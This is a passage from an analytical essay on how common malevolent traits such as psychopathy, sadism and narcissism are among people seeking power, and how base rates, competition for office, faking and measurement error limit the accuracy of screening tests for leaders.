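Some respondents also joke or click without reading. Suppose that 4% of people choose their answers at random. Two of the five options count as agreement, so these people add 1.6 percentage points, which is more than the genuine cases of a trait with a base rate of 1%. Random clicking alone could explain the 16.7% only if about 42% of respondents did it. That seems too many for this dataset, so most of those who agreed probably meant something by it, though they may have meant only that they were furious with someone.

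In a different survey, researchers asked 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia what share of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever. In the raw data, a quarter of the Chinese respondents put the share at 58% or more. The researchers then removed everyone who had failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly, given an impossible year of birth or badly contradicted themselves, which left 1,084 people, about a third of the original number. Among the remaining Chinese respondents, a quarter put the share at 10% or more.

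The researchers also used a stricter measure, which was more reliable. It counted people only if they agreed that someone should create a hell for evil people if none existed, chose "forever" from 11 possible durations of extreme pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. Between 11% and 14% of respondents qualified in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and between 19% and 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Putting the inattentive respondents back in made little difference to these proportions. Three of the seven possible answers to the question about hell counted as agreement, so someone clicking at random would pass about 4% of the time (3/7 × 1/11), which is too rarely to account for the result.

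Requiring several consistent answers is an easy way to reduce false positives, but a disturbing number of people still seem to endorse endless torture. However, they were answering a question about an imaginary punishment for the worst people they could think of, and paid online panels do not represent whole countries. Agreement with the idea of creating a hell correlated only weakly with scores on a sadism questionnaire (0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Many of these people may have a harsh idea of justice and no particular taste for cruelty.

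### From the trait to mass harm

A screen for positions of great power is meant to find people who would use that power to harm others on a massive scale. Most people with callous or sadistic traits would not do so. One way to estimate how many people would is to multiply a series of proportions, each applying only to the people who remain after the previous step.

Suppose that 4.5% of adults are psychopathic by some broad definition, that a quarter of them are callous without being reckless, and that a tenth of that smaller group would cause mass harm for their own ends if they could get away with it. The product is 0.045 × 0.25 × 0.10, or about 0.11%, which is roughly 1 adult in 900. Only the 4.5% comes from data, and the other two numbers are guesses used to illustrate the method.

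The shares must be conditional because the traits are correlated. If a quarter of adults were callous and three-quarters were cautious, multiplying these shares would overestimate how many adults are both, since callous people are more likely than others to be reckless. Researchers would have to measure how common caution is among callous people.

A chain of guesses is also very uncertain. If each of the two guesses could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the base rate could range from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 8,000. With the example test, the chance that a flagged person is dangerous would then range from 5% to 0.06%.

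The chain also leaves out people who would cause mass harm without having the trait, for instance out of ideological conviction. Suppose that 1% of people have the trait, and that a tenth of them would cause mass harm, compared with 1 in 1,000 of everyone else. In a population of 100,000, 100 people with the trait and 99 without it would cause mass harm, so even a perfect test for the trait would miss about half of the dangerous people.

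The example test would do worse, flagging 80 of the 100 dangerous people with the trait but only about 16 of the 99 without it, if it responds only to the trait. Its sensitivity to danger would be about 48%, and its likelihood ratio would fall from 5 to about 3. An official should therefore ask whether a quoted base rate and sensitivity refer to the same target. A high base rate and accuracy figures for a common trait are little guide to a rare kind of conduct.

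Direct evidence on such rare conduct is scarce, and researchers often find no cases, though the base rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no cases among N randomly chosen people is (1 − p)^N. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, which gives the **rule of three**. Under this rule, the upper 95% bound on the rate is roughly 3/N when there are no cases among N people.

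Under one of the six definitions in the Spanish study, none of the 682 people was a clinical psychopath. By the rule of three, the rate under that definition could still be as high as 3/682, or 0.44%. The rule also assumes a random sample, which the study did not have. To show that a rate is below 1 in 1,000, researchers need to test about 3,000 people and find no cases, and to show that it is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000.

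The bound of 3/N also assumes that the method detects every case. If it detects only 80% of them, the bound rises to 3/(0.8 × N), or 3.75/N. A method may detect almost no one who is willing to cause mass harm, because people who have never had power over others have had no occasion to show that willingness. A long record without atrocities in a small group is even weaker evidence. If none of the last 50 people to hold an office committed one, the rate among people who reach that office could still be about 6%, or higher if some of the 50 never had the opportunity.

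## How competition for power changes the base rate

Surveys of ordinary adults give the right base rate for a screen only if dangerous people are as common among candidates for power as among everyone else. They may not be, because someone who runs a country or a large company wanted the position, beat rivals for it and held on to it, and each of these steps could favour callous people or weed them out.

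In *How many politicians are psychopaths?*, from the newsletter The Garden of Forking Paths, the political scientist Brian Klaas argues that psychopaths easily clear the three hurdles of seeking, obtaining and keeping power. Most people never seek power. When Klaas asks lecture audiences whether they would trade careers with a member of Congress or Parliament, few raise their hands. The minority who do run may weigh the decision differently. In 1972 the political scientist G. S. Black modelled the decision to run for office as u = PB − C, where P is the chance of winning, B the benefit of winning and C the cost of running. A narcissist may overestimate P. Someone who craves control will value B highly, and someone who feels no shame will find C lower, because for most people C includes pandering to strangers while opponents dig through their past. Blais and Pruysers, among others, have found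 that people who score higher on narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy are more interested in running.

Winning power depends on other people's judgement. Charm and a readiness to lie can help a candidate, but party colleagues may have seen enough of the candidate to prefer someone else. Keeping power is different from winning it, because a ruthless leader may outlast every rival or make so many enemies that they unite.

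Power may also change people: a decent candidate may turn callous after twenty years of flattery. Screening candidates can't detect a trait they don't have yet. If power produces the trait, the rate among people in office overstates the rate among candidates.

The base rate therefore depends on when people are tested. Among all applicants, it is higher than in the general population only because of who seeks power. Among the last few contenders, it also includes any increase the competition has caused so far. Among people already in office, it includes the full increase from both, but testing them then is too late to keep anyone out.

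### A model of selection

A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much competition could raise the base rate. In the model, every adult has two scores, one for the trait and one for advancement. The advancement score covers everything that helps a person gain power, including ambition, talent, family connections and luck. The model assumes that both scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of r (technically, that they are jointly normal). The square of r is the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for. With r = 0.07, the trait accounts for about 0.5% of the variation in advancement, and with r = 0.3 it accounts for 9%. The people with the highest advancement scores get the power, and the base rate among them is the share who are in the top 1% for the trait.

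If the people who get power average m standard deviations above the mean on advancement, they average r × m above it on the trait. Their trait scores vary almost as widely as everyone else's, with a standard deviation of about √(1 − r²). The top 1% of the public starts at 2.33 standard deviations, so the share of leaders above that line is roughly the area of a standard bell curve to the right of

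(2.33 − r × m)/√(1 − r²).

The most successful 1% of people have advancement scores that average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. If r = 0.3, their trait scores average 0.80 standard deviations above the mean. The formula then gives (2.33 − 0.80)/0.954, or 1.60, and about 5.5% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. Allowing for differences in advancement within this group raises the estimated share with the trait slightly, to 5.6%.

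The table gives the share of leaders in the top 1% of the trait for three correlations. The middle one, 0.16, is an estimate for narcissism from the research on leaders.

| Who gets power | r = 0.07 | r = 0.16 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, at random | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Most successful 1 in 100 | 1.6% | 2.7% | 5.6% |
| Most successful 1 in 10,000 | 2.0% | 4.3% | 12% |
| Most successful 1 in a million | 2.4% | 6.0% | 19% |

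With these base rates, the example test has the following positive predictive values:

| Who takes the test | r = 0.07 | r = 0.16 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, at random | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Most successful 1 in 100 | 8% | 12% | 23% |
| Most successful 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 18% | 40% |
| Most successful 1 in a million | 11% | 24% | 54% |

A correlation of 0.3 would raise the share of flags that are correct from almost none to about half, but only for the very top positions. With a correlation of 0.07, about nine in ten flags are wrong even for those positions. In every cell of the first table, at least four in five leaders don't have the trait.

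### Why a small correlation matters more at the top

With r = 0.3, the most successful 1 in 100 people score on average 0.80 standard deviations above the public's average on the trait, and the most successful 1 in a million score 1.48 above it. That gap less than doubles between the two groups, but the share of people above the 2.33 line more than triples. This is because a bell curve rises steeply from its tail towards its middle, so each further shift to the right moves a denser part of the curve over the line.

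The multiplication is stronger for rarer traits. Suppose that the dangerous people are the top 1 in 1,000, as in the central example. With r = 0.3, they make up about 0.8% of the most successful 1 in 100, or 8 times their share of the public, and about 4.6% of the most successful 1 in a million, or 46 times their share. If the example test flagged someone in the 1-in-a-million group, the chance that the person is dangerous would be 20%, compared with 0.5% for a flagged member of the public. With r = 0.07, the trait would be only three times as common in that group as in the public, and the chance would be about 1.5%.

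These results depend heavily on the assumption of bell curves. Researchers measure correlations among students, employees and middle managers, and the model extrapolates from them to people at the top, whom almost no study includes. Other assumptions fit the same data but give very different answers for that group.

If competition works as in the model until it has picked out the most successful 1 in 100, and luck decides everything afterwards, then with r = 0.3 the share with the trait stays at 5.6% from that level up. If people with the trait instead keep the same advantage at every stage, the share keeps rising. Getting into the top 1 in 100 multiplied the odds that a person has the trait by about 5.8, and two more contests with the same advantage, each promoting 1 in 100, would raise the share to about two-thirds. The normal model gives 19%, which is between these two results, because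 the advantage shrinks at each stage without disappearing.

| Share with the trait among the most successful 1 in a million | Starting from r = 0.07 | Starting from r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Luck decides everything above 1 in 100 | 1.6% | 5.6% |
| Normal model | 2.4% | 19% |
| Same advantage at every stage | 4% | 67% |

The advantage could even reverse at the extreme. If callousness helps a career up to a point and then ruins it, the most callous people could be rarer at the top than in the public, even though callousness and career success are positively correlated across the whole population. Althaus and Baumann's point about impulsiveness also applies, since people who can't control themselves tend to drop out early.

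### Managers and other leaders

Headlines such as "1 in 5 CEOs is a psychopath" prompted Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé to combine 92 studies of psychopathic traits and leadership. According to Iowa State University, where Credé worked, the team found that people with these traits were somewhat more likely to become leaders, but that the relationship was weak and the headlines were overblown. Landay and Harms add in their own summary that such leaders were slightly less effective at fostering productivity and that their employees strongly disliked them.

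The lowest correlation in the model, 0.07, represents a weak link of this kind. If the link is that weak, Landay's team is right about ordinary companies, where the rate would rise from 1% to less than 2%. It would not rise much further for heads of government. Even so, Landay and Harms write that organisations are failing to screen out potentially destructive people, at least among men.

The results differed by sex. Men with psychopathic tendencies were more likely to become leaders, while women with the same tendencies received worse ratings as leaders. If that holds for high office, the base rate among male candidates is higher than the combined rate for both sexes.

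The result also depends on what counts as becoming a leader. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* notes that the meta-analysis found a positive correlation with some indicators, such as the number of leadership positions held, but not with others, such as peer ratings of informal leadership. People with these traits may seek positions more often, without groups especially wanting to follow them. Or they may exaggerate their careers when researchers ask.

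The link is stronger for narcissism, and the studies reveal more about how it arises. Grijalva, Harms and colleagues (2015), in *Narcissism and Leadership*, combined 18 samples totaling 3,131 people. Most were undergraduates who took part in exercises such as leaderless group discussions, after which observers or other members rated who had led. The correlation between narcissism and emerging as a leader was 0.12, or 0.16 after correcting for measurement error. It was 0.17 among undergraduates and 0.12 among working adults.

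The correlation was 0.18 where the raters had known the person for less than a week and 0.09 where they had known them longer. The margins of error overlap, so the difference could be due to chance, but it agrees with an earlier study by Paulhus, in which groups met repeatedly over several weeks. Members described the narcissists as confident and entertaining after the first meeting, but as hostile, arrogant and cold by the end. Choosing people on a first impression, as voters do in a short television campaign, may therefore favour narcissists more than promotion by people who have worked with them for years does.

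Extraversion can account for the whole correlation of 0.16 between narcissism and emerging as a leader. Narcissism had a correlation of 0.55 with extraversion, which had a correlation of 0.33 with emerging as a leader, and the product of the two is 0.18. So groups seem to choose outgoing people, some of whom are narcissists. This still raises the base rate of narcissism among leaders, but a shy narcissist would have no advantage.

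Supervisors, peers and subordinates, taken together, rated narcissists who became leaders about as effective as other leaders. The correlation between narcissism and rated effectiveness was 0.03. When leaders rated themselves, it was 0.29.

Although the average relationship was flat, Grijalva and colleagues found signs of a curve, with moderately narcissistic leaders doing best. Landay and Harms suggest the same for psychopathic tendencies, since some boldness helps a leader make hard decisions while recklessness and nastiness do not. If so, extreme cases should have more trouble keeping power than the normal model assumes. However, in *Psychopathy and leadership effectiveness*, Vergauwe, Hofmans and colleagues (2021) compared leaders' self-descriptions with their subordinates' ratings in two samples, of 178 and 668 pairs. They found little support for a curve, but did find that different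 components of psychopathy had different effects.

Competition for power complicates any estimate of the base rate, because the component of psychopathy that helps people rise may not be the one that makes them dangerous. Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues (2012), in *Fearless Dominance and the US Presidency*, estimated the psychopathic traits of the 42 American presidents up to George W. Bush from personality ratings by historical experts. Popular Science's *Fearless Dominance* (2012) reports that boldness, one of those traits, was common among the presidents and was associated with better ratings of their performance. Competition that selected for boldness would raise the average psychopathy score without increasing the number of sadists.

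### Prevalence figures for managers

Some researchers have counted psychopaths among managers directly, and their figures imply a larger excess. In 2010 Babiak, Neumann and Hare published a study of 203 corporate professionals whose companies had chosen them for management development programmes. Eight of them, or 3.9%, reached the usual cut-off on the Psychopathy Checklist. That is about three times the pooled rate of 1.2% for studies that used the Checklist. But with only eight cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. The companies also chose the participants, so the rate may not apply to their other managers.

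In the meta-analysis by Sanz-García and colleagues, the pooled rate for samples from organisations was 12.9%. It comes from only three samples, so one high figure, such as Fritzon and colleagues' 21%, can raise it a great deal. That 21% matches the headline about one in five chief executives. If scores follow a bell curve, 6.7% of the public would reach the cut-off Fritzon and colleagues used, so the rate among their professionals was about three times the public's. Comparing the 21% with a public rate of 1% gives a ratio of 21, but the 1% comes from a stricter definition.

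Even a threefold excess at that cut-off is hard to reconcile with a weak correlation. In the normal model, it requires an r of about 0.27 if the professionals were the most successful 1% of adults, and about 0.43 if they were the most successful 10%. Either these traits help careers much more than Landay's team found, or the sample was unusual, or the questionnaire gives high scores for qualities that ambitious professionals tend to have anyway.

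### Politicians

Politicians rarely fill in questionnaires about their own cruelty, but Maier, Dian and Oschatz persuaded an unusually large number to do so for *Who Are the "Dark" Politicians?* (2022). They invited all 3,842 candidates in six German state elections in 2021 and 2022, and 43.5% took part. Removing people who had rushed through the survey left 1,632 candidates. The candidates rated six statements, such as "I want my rivals to fail" and "People who mess with me always regret it", from 1 to 5.

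The average was 2.50, with a standard deviation of 0.70. A sample of German students had scored 0.5 to 0.7 points lower, or 0.7 to 1.0 of the candidates' standard deviations. If that gap were real, and the public had the students' average and the candidates' standard deviation, 5% to 9% of the candidates would be in the public's top 1%. But the students had answered longer questionnaires with different statements, and even a perfectly kind candidate wants rivals to fail, because a candidate can't win an election unless rivals lose.

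A comparison within the survey avoids this problem, since all the candidates answered the same six statements. Candidates who won a seat scored 0.13 points lower than those who lost, after Maier and colleagues controlled for age, sex, ideology and whether the candidate already held a seat. The difference almost vanished when they also controlled for general personality traits such as honesty and agreeableness. But those traits overlap with the dark ones, so the simpler comparison is better for estimating the base rate among winners. In both comparisons, candidates who described themselves as ruthless had no advantage in the election. Candidates already in parliament scored about the same as challengers, which is some evidence against a strong effect of holding or keeping office. But incumbents were less likely to take part in the survey, and the most ruthless of them may have been the least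 interested.

So any excess in this group must come from who runs for office, not from who wins. Members of a state parliament also have far less than supreme power.

*A scoping review of research literature* (Smith, Hachen and colleagues, 2025) covers 40 studies of such traits in politicians. Outsiders rated the politicians in 80% of the studies, and half of the studies were about the United States alone. Only five studies covered sadism. All five relied on outside observers, and together they covered five men: Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Adolf Hitler, Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong-Il. So nobody really knows how common sadism is among politicians, although it is the trait that matters most in the worst scenarios.

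Ratings by outsiders depend heavily on who gives them. When American voters rated Trump's Machiavellianism on a short questionnaire, strong Democrats gave him an average of 6.5 and strong Republicans 3.8. Experts may be less partisan, but they too judge a public performance. An analysis of 49 leading candidates in 22 countries found an average expert rating of 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, equivalent to 3.6 on the German scale. That is more than a point above the German candidates' self-ratings. Leading politicians may have darker personalities than candidates for state parliaments, or people may judge others more harshly than themselves.

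Smith and colleagues report that when Nai compared experts' ratings of 122 candidates in 55 elections between 2016 and 2018, each extra point of rated psychopathy went with a 6% higher vote share. Narcissism helped some right-wing candidates, and Machiavellianism made no significant difference. The psychopathy finding conflicts with the German result, in which self-described ruthlessness brought no advantage. Both could be right if aggressive campaigning attracts votes and also leads experts to rate a candidate higher on psychopathy, whatever the candidate is like in private. Voters or party members may also want leaders with these traits. PoliticsHome reports that in a survey of members of five British parties, those on the right quite liked narcissistic and Machiavellian leaders.

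More recent work has mostly studied how dark traits affect politics rather than how common they are. *Ripping the public apart* (Nai, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, 2025) uses ratings of more than 90 leading candidates in 40 elections to study hostility between rival camps of voters. Maier's group has extended its German surveys to 2,328 candidates in 12 elections and found that those with darker traits campaign more negatively. Neither project has the matched sample of the public needed to estimate the excess.

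In Sweden, competition for political office appears to select for ability. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked the records of more than 200,000 candidates between 1982 and 2010 to data on the whole population. For men born between 1951 and 1980, the data included military tests of intelligence and leadership potential, which nearly all of them took at 18 or 19. Politicians scored higher than the public and their own siblings. The advantage was smallest among candidates who lost and increased from local councillors to mayors to members of parliament.

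The young men took these tests before any of them had power, so power could not have affected their scores, and they had no reason to present themselves as future politicians. The study is good evidence that competition can select for desirable qualities, but it does not show that Swedish politicians are kinder than other Swedes, because intelligent people can be cruel and a clever manipulator could do well on both tests. Swedish parties also rank their own candidates, and 72% of the members of parliament elected in 2010 had previously won a seat on a local council, so colleagues have plenty of time to form an opinion of them. Given the research on narcissism and first impressions, that may be a better filter than a campaign among strangers.

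### Can the excess be 25-fold or 100-fold?

Klaas writes that psychopaths are between four and a hundred times as common in leadership positions as in the public, depending on the study, and that the figure is closer to 25 in some of the best studies. He names no study for these numbers in the essay, and acknowledges that they depend on how researchers measure psychopathy.

No more than 100% of leaders can be psychopaths, so the rate in the public limits how much more common psychopaths can be among leaders. They can be 100 times as common only if the public rate is 1% or less. If 4.5% of the public were psychopaths, as the pooled studies suggest, a rate 25 times as high among leaders would be 112%, which is impossible. With the Checklist's public rate of 1.2%, the same multiple would make 30% of leaders psychopaths, more than twice the pooled rate for samples from organisations.

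The model gives the correlation that each claim requires, if psychopaths are the top 1% of the trait:

| Excess over the public | Among the most successful 1 in 100 | Among the most successful 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | r = 0.23 | r = 0.12 |
| 25 times | r = 0.68 | r = 0.34 |
| 100 times | Every leader a psychopath | Every leader a psychopath |

*Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*, an online survey of 3,388 people that focused on leadership, found mostly small or at best medium associations. Psychologists usually call a correlation of about 0.3 medium. A fourfold excess of psychopathy is therefore believable for very high positions and perhaps for some lower ones. A 25-fold excess among managers or members of parliament is implausible, because it would require a correlation of 0.68, which would make psychopathy one of the main causes of success.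 If the correlation were 0.07, even a fourfold excess would require leaders to be more than eight standard deviations above average in advancement, and we would expect fewer than one such person among everyone who has ever lived.

Klaas's higher figures are more plausible for a narrower trait and a more extreme position. If psychopaths are the 1 in 1,000 people who score highest on the trait, a correlation somewhat below 0.3 between the trait and success would make them 25 times as common among the most successful 1 in a million as in the general population. A correlation of nearly 0.4 would make them 100 times as common. Even then, only one in ten of those leaders would be a psychopath.

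### The argument from dictators

People often support a high base rate by listing tyrants, most of whom were plainly cruel, but this selects rulers for their atrocities before considering their personalities. It leaves out callous rulers who did little harm and the many rulers nobody remembers.

Suppose that competition for power doesn't favour the trait, so that 1% of rulers have it, the same as the public. Suppose also that half of the rulers with the trait commit mass murder, compared with 1 in 200 of the others. Among 10,000 rulers, 50 of the 100 with the trait would become mass murderers, and so would about 50 of the 9,900 without it. About half of these tyrants would have the trait, although 99% of rulers would not. A list of tyrants therefore can't show how common the trait is among rulers, though it can support the claim that the trait is dangerous in a ruler if the tyrants are compared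 with other rulers.

The same reasoning applies to a 2022 study that Klaas describes, in which people who had committed war crimes and crimes against humanity scored much higher on psychopathy. That finding is about perpetrators, so it doesn't establish the base rate of psychopathy among everyone who might become one.

Hindsight makes the problem worse. In the studies that Smith and colleagues review, academics and people who had lived under the regimes gave Hitler, Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong-Il high scores for sadistic and narcissistic personality disorder. The raters knew what the three men had done, and this probably affected their scores. Haviland and colleagues compared personality ratings of 42 leaders with a profile of the typical psychopath, and the 13 controversial leaders resembled it more than the 29 respected ones (0.21 against −0.14). Since a leader's crimes affect both the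 personality rating and the reputation, some of that difference would appear even if personality had no influence on conduct.

### Why autocracies may differ

Nearly all of the better evidence comes from democracies and companies, where voters, colleagues, courts or shareholders can stop a person's rise. The correlation between malevolence and power may be higher in autocracies. If rivals settle a leadership struggle with arrests and killings, people who are unwilling to order them will lose or never compete. Nobody has measured r for such a struggle, but in the model, raising r from 0.07 to 0.3 increases the trait's prevalence among the most successful 1 in a million from 2.4% to 19%.

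Length of rule also affects the base rate. Suppose that 5% of the people who take power in autocracies have the trait, and that they stay in power three times as long as the others because they are quicker to eliminate rivals. About 14% of sitting autocrats would then have the trait at any given time. The relevant base rate would be 14% for someone negotiating with today's autocrats and 5% for someone screening the next set of contenders.

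Nai and Toros (2020) studied 157 candidates in 81 elections and found that experts rated those with autocratic leanings higher on dark personality traits. In a 2025 AlphaGalileo press release, *Politicians' dark personalities deepen political divisions*, Nai says that these traits are particularly frequent in authoritarian leaders and populists. However, the 2020 study leaves out rulers who never faced an election of any kind. Experts may also infer a dark personality from autocratic behaviour, in which case part of the association is true by definition.

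Some autocrats inherit power instead of competing for it, as Kim Jong-Il did from his father and hereditary monarchs have for most of history. Inheritance removes much of the selection for ambition and ruthlessness, so the base rate of dangerous traits among heirs could be close to the public's, apart from whatever they inherit or learn from a parent who had to fight for power. But inheritance also removes the chance that colleagues or voters will notice a candidate is cruel and choose someone else.

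## How accurate a test is on the people actually screened

The calculations so far assume that the example test is equally accurate whoever takes it. Real tests work better on some groups than on others. Candidates for power may be particularly hard to test accurately, since many have had years of practice at making a good impression.

Suppose that 1% of the public is dangerous but 5% of candidates are, because competition favours the trait. Suppose also that dangerous candidates hide it so well that the test catches only 30% of them instead of 80%, while the false positive rate stays at 16%. The results for 10,000 people from each group are:

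| | Public | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous people flagged | 80 of 100 | 150 of 500 |
| Harmless people flagged | 1,584 | 1,520 |
| Chance that a flagged person is dangerous | 4.8% | 9.0% |
| Chance that a cleared person is dangerous | 0.24% | 4.2% |

The likelihood ratio falls from 5 to about 1.9 (0.30/0.16), but the higher base rate more than offsets this. The test now flags about one dangerous person for every 10 harmless people, compared with one for every 20 before. An official who looked only at the flags would conclude that the test works better on candidates, although it misses 350 of the 500 dangerous ones. A clear result is nearly worthless, since it lowers the chance that a candidate is dangerous only from 5% to 4.2%.

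If the sensitivity fell below 16%, dangerous candidates would pass more often than harmless ones, and a flag would count in a candidate's favour.

The 30% is an invented figure. We should expect sensitivity to fall somewhat, mainly because researchers develop these tests on unusual people and because candidates lie.

### Prisoners, patients and candidates

The **spectrum effect** is the change in a test's accuracy from one group of people to another. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain it with a condition that comes in degrees, such as high blood pressure. A cutoff separates healthy from ill, and the test measures each person's level with some error. A small error can misclassify someone near the cutoff but not someone far from it, so the test makes more mistakes in a group with many people near the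 cutoff.

In one hypothetical example, researchers try out a test for bacterial infection on 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 patients from its orthopaedic clinic. The test's sensitivity and specificity are both 97% in these patients, but 72% and 92% in the general population, which has more borderline cases. If 10% of a family doctor's patients have the infection, a positive result would be right 78% of the time based on the hospital figures, but 50% of the time based on the population figures.

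Real studies have the same problem. Lijmer and colleagues reviewed 184 studies of diagnostic accuracy and found that those which recruited patients and healthy people separately overestimated performance about threefold, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation* criticises a study of whether trained police officers can recognise drugged drivers. The study included only drivers whom other officers had already arrested and whose impairment was apparent on a brief examination.

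Research on psychopathy relies heavily on prisoners. Althaus and Baumann point out that people usually get a diagnosis because they have committed a crime or have severe problems, so someone with good impulse control and decent mental health may never get one. A brain-scan classifier trained on diagnosed psychopaths might therefore learn the characteristics of the ones who get caught.

The spectrum effect doesn't always make flags less reliable. In a simulation by Usher-Smith and colleagues, lowering everyone's scores made the condition rarer and reduced sensitivity, but raised specificity and the likelihood ratio because fewer healthy people were just below the line. A test from a prison might therefore miss a larger share of the dangerous people in a milder group and still produce more trustworthy flags. Competition for power could partly reverse this by raising the average level of the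 trait among candidates. It is hard to predict which effect would be larger, and neither includes the effect of lying.

### When candidates lie

People describe themselves more favourably when they want something from the tester. *Testing personality in student selection* cites a meta-analysis of 20 studies that tested the same people at high and low stakes. Applicants scored moderately higher when the stakes were high. Applicants don't all exaggerate equally. *Using the multidimensional nominal response model to model faking in questionnaire data* cites an estimate by König and colleagues that 32% of American job applicants exaggerate their good qualities.

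Unequal faking does the most damage. On the National Research Council's bell-curve model, dangerous people score about 1.8 standard deviations higher than harmless ones on the example test. If people lower their scores by one standard deviation and the cut-off stays where it is, the results depend on who does it:

| Who lowers their score | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
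| Nobody | 80% | 16% | 5 |
| Everybody | 44% | 2.3% | 19 |
| Only dangerous people | 44% | 16% | 2.7 |

When everyone fakes by the same amount, the effect is the same as raising the cut-off, so the tester can undo it by lowering the cut-off. When only dangerous people fake, no cut-off restores the lost accuracy. If they lowered their scores by two standard deviations, the test would catch 12% of them and flag 16% of everyone else.

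Some evidence suggests that dangerous people would be better at faking their answers. *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types* (2025) cites research in which people with psychopathic traits were better than others at falsifying a questionnaire to make a good impression. *Biased Symptom Reporting and Antisocial Behaviour in Forensic Samples* describes a forensic sample in which 50% of the people below a questionnaire's cut-off for psychopathy had answered in a highly socially desirable way, compared with 12% of those above it. Many of the low scorers may have been hiding psychopathic traits. But the difference may also arise because people with these traits hold less desirable attitudes and admit to them.

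Some questionnaires include a "lie scale", a set of statements so virtuous that an honest person would not agree with all of them. In direct tests, scores on such scales were unrelated to faking, according to *Can People With Higher Versus Lower Scores on Impression Management or Self-Monitoring*. The scales may also miss clever liars. Dukanovic and Krpan (2025), in *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring*, cite a study in which candidates with higher cognitive ability scored lower on lie scales, possibly because they recognised what the statements were for.

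### Are tests that resist faking too noisy?

Althaus and Baumann hoped for tests that a clever liar cannot manipulate, perhaps using brain recordings. Jamie Harris (2024) argued in *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence to tackle x- and s-risks* that such tests deserve more work. Harris thought that early progress should be easy because the field was neglected, and that even noisy, imperfect screening is probably better than none.

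William McAuliffe disagreed in a reply. McAuliffe's doctoral research was about reducing the effect of self-presentation on measures of good and bad character, and McAuliffe began it optimistic but ended much more pessimistic. McAuliffe wrote that tests that are harder to fake are also much noisier, so the ones people can fake tend to predict individual behaviour better despite their bias. Getting a clearer signal might require something as invasive as collecting, without permission, everything a person has written online. McAuliffe also said the field was not neglected, since psychologists have put considerable effort into questionnaires that resist faking.

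Clare Diane Harris, another commenter, agreed about questionnaires, calling them worse than useless for screening. But Harris wanted to investigate a combination of measures that are hard to fake, such as how a person's pupils react to distressing pictures, how strongly they startle and their brain's electrical activity. Many of the effects in this research are small, so Harris didn't expect any one measure to be useful by itself. An expensive set of tests could still be worthwhile for the few positions where the stakes are highest.

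Whether noise is worse than faking depends on how much there is of each. Suppose faking has reduced the example test's sensitivity to 30%, with a false positive rate of 16%. On the Council's model, a test that nobody can fake would match that with an AUC of only 0.63, and with an AUC of 0.70 it would catch 40% of dangerous people. But if faking had reduced the example test's sensitivity only to 44%, the unfakeable test would need an AUC of about 0.72 to match it. McAuliffe's objection is therefore strongest if most dangerous candidates are mediocre at faking.

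Two recent studies give McAuliffe some support. In one, Dukanovic and Krpan compared a questionnaire with a chatbot that inferred personality from open-ended answers, using 159 job candidates and other professionals, mostly from Serbia and Montenegro. The chatbot's scores were less affected by socially desirable answers, but they didn't significantly predict real-world outcomes. The study tested only one custom-built chatbot, which measured ordinary personality traits, so a better one might well succeed.

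The other study casts doubt on tests of emotional response, as Larsen's criticism of the theory did. *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types* pooled eight studies, mostly of male offenders, and found a correlation of −0.01 between psychopathy and responses on emotional tasks (95% interval −0.11 to 0.09). But the tasks varied widely, and the researchers left out brain and bodily recordings because too few studies had them. The result is therefore weak evidence about pupil responses or startle reflexes.

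Police forces also test officers' integrity by secretly staging situations. An officer who doesn't know about a test has no particular reason to act well for it. Such tests are expensive and constantly need new scenarios, and a patient person who suspects one can behave well until after the appointment.

### Too few known cases

To measure a test's sensitivity, researchers need people who definitely have the trait. If they find ten and the test flags eight, their best estimate is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 97%. If the true sensitivity were 44%, the test would flag eight or more of the ten only about 2.5% of the time. If it were 97%, the test would flag eight or fewer about as rarely.

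At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance that a flagged person is dangerous stays below 1% across the interval, rising from about 0.3% at the bottom to 0.6% at the top. The miss rate is much less certain. The test could miss anywhere from 3% to 56% of dangerous people, and anyone relying on it to keep tyrants out needs a narrower estimate.

Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either way would take roughly 250 known cases. If 1 person in 1,000 is dangerous, researchers would have to examine about 250,000 people to find that many cases, using another method that makes no mistakes. The false positive rate is much easier to estimate because almost everyone is harmless.

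Rarity also leads researchers to use weaker study designs. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, wanted to evaluate hearing tests for children starting school. Hearing loss was so uncommon that they had to recruit affected and unaffected children separately, a design that tends to exaggerate a test's accuracy. Researchers studying future tyrants would have to do the same, but without a hospital clinic to recruit them from.

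Sensitivity measured on known cases can be too high, because people who have already been identified may also be easier for the test to detect. Suppose the test catches 80% of known cases but only 20% of dangerous people who have never aroused suspicion, and that there are two such people for each known case. Its sensitivity across all dangerous people is then 40%. Studying more known cases would make the estimate more precise, but the estimate would stay near 80%.

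### From a high score to harmful conduct

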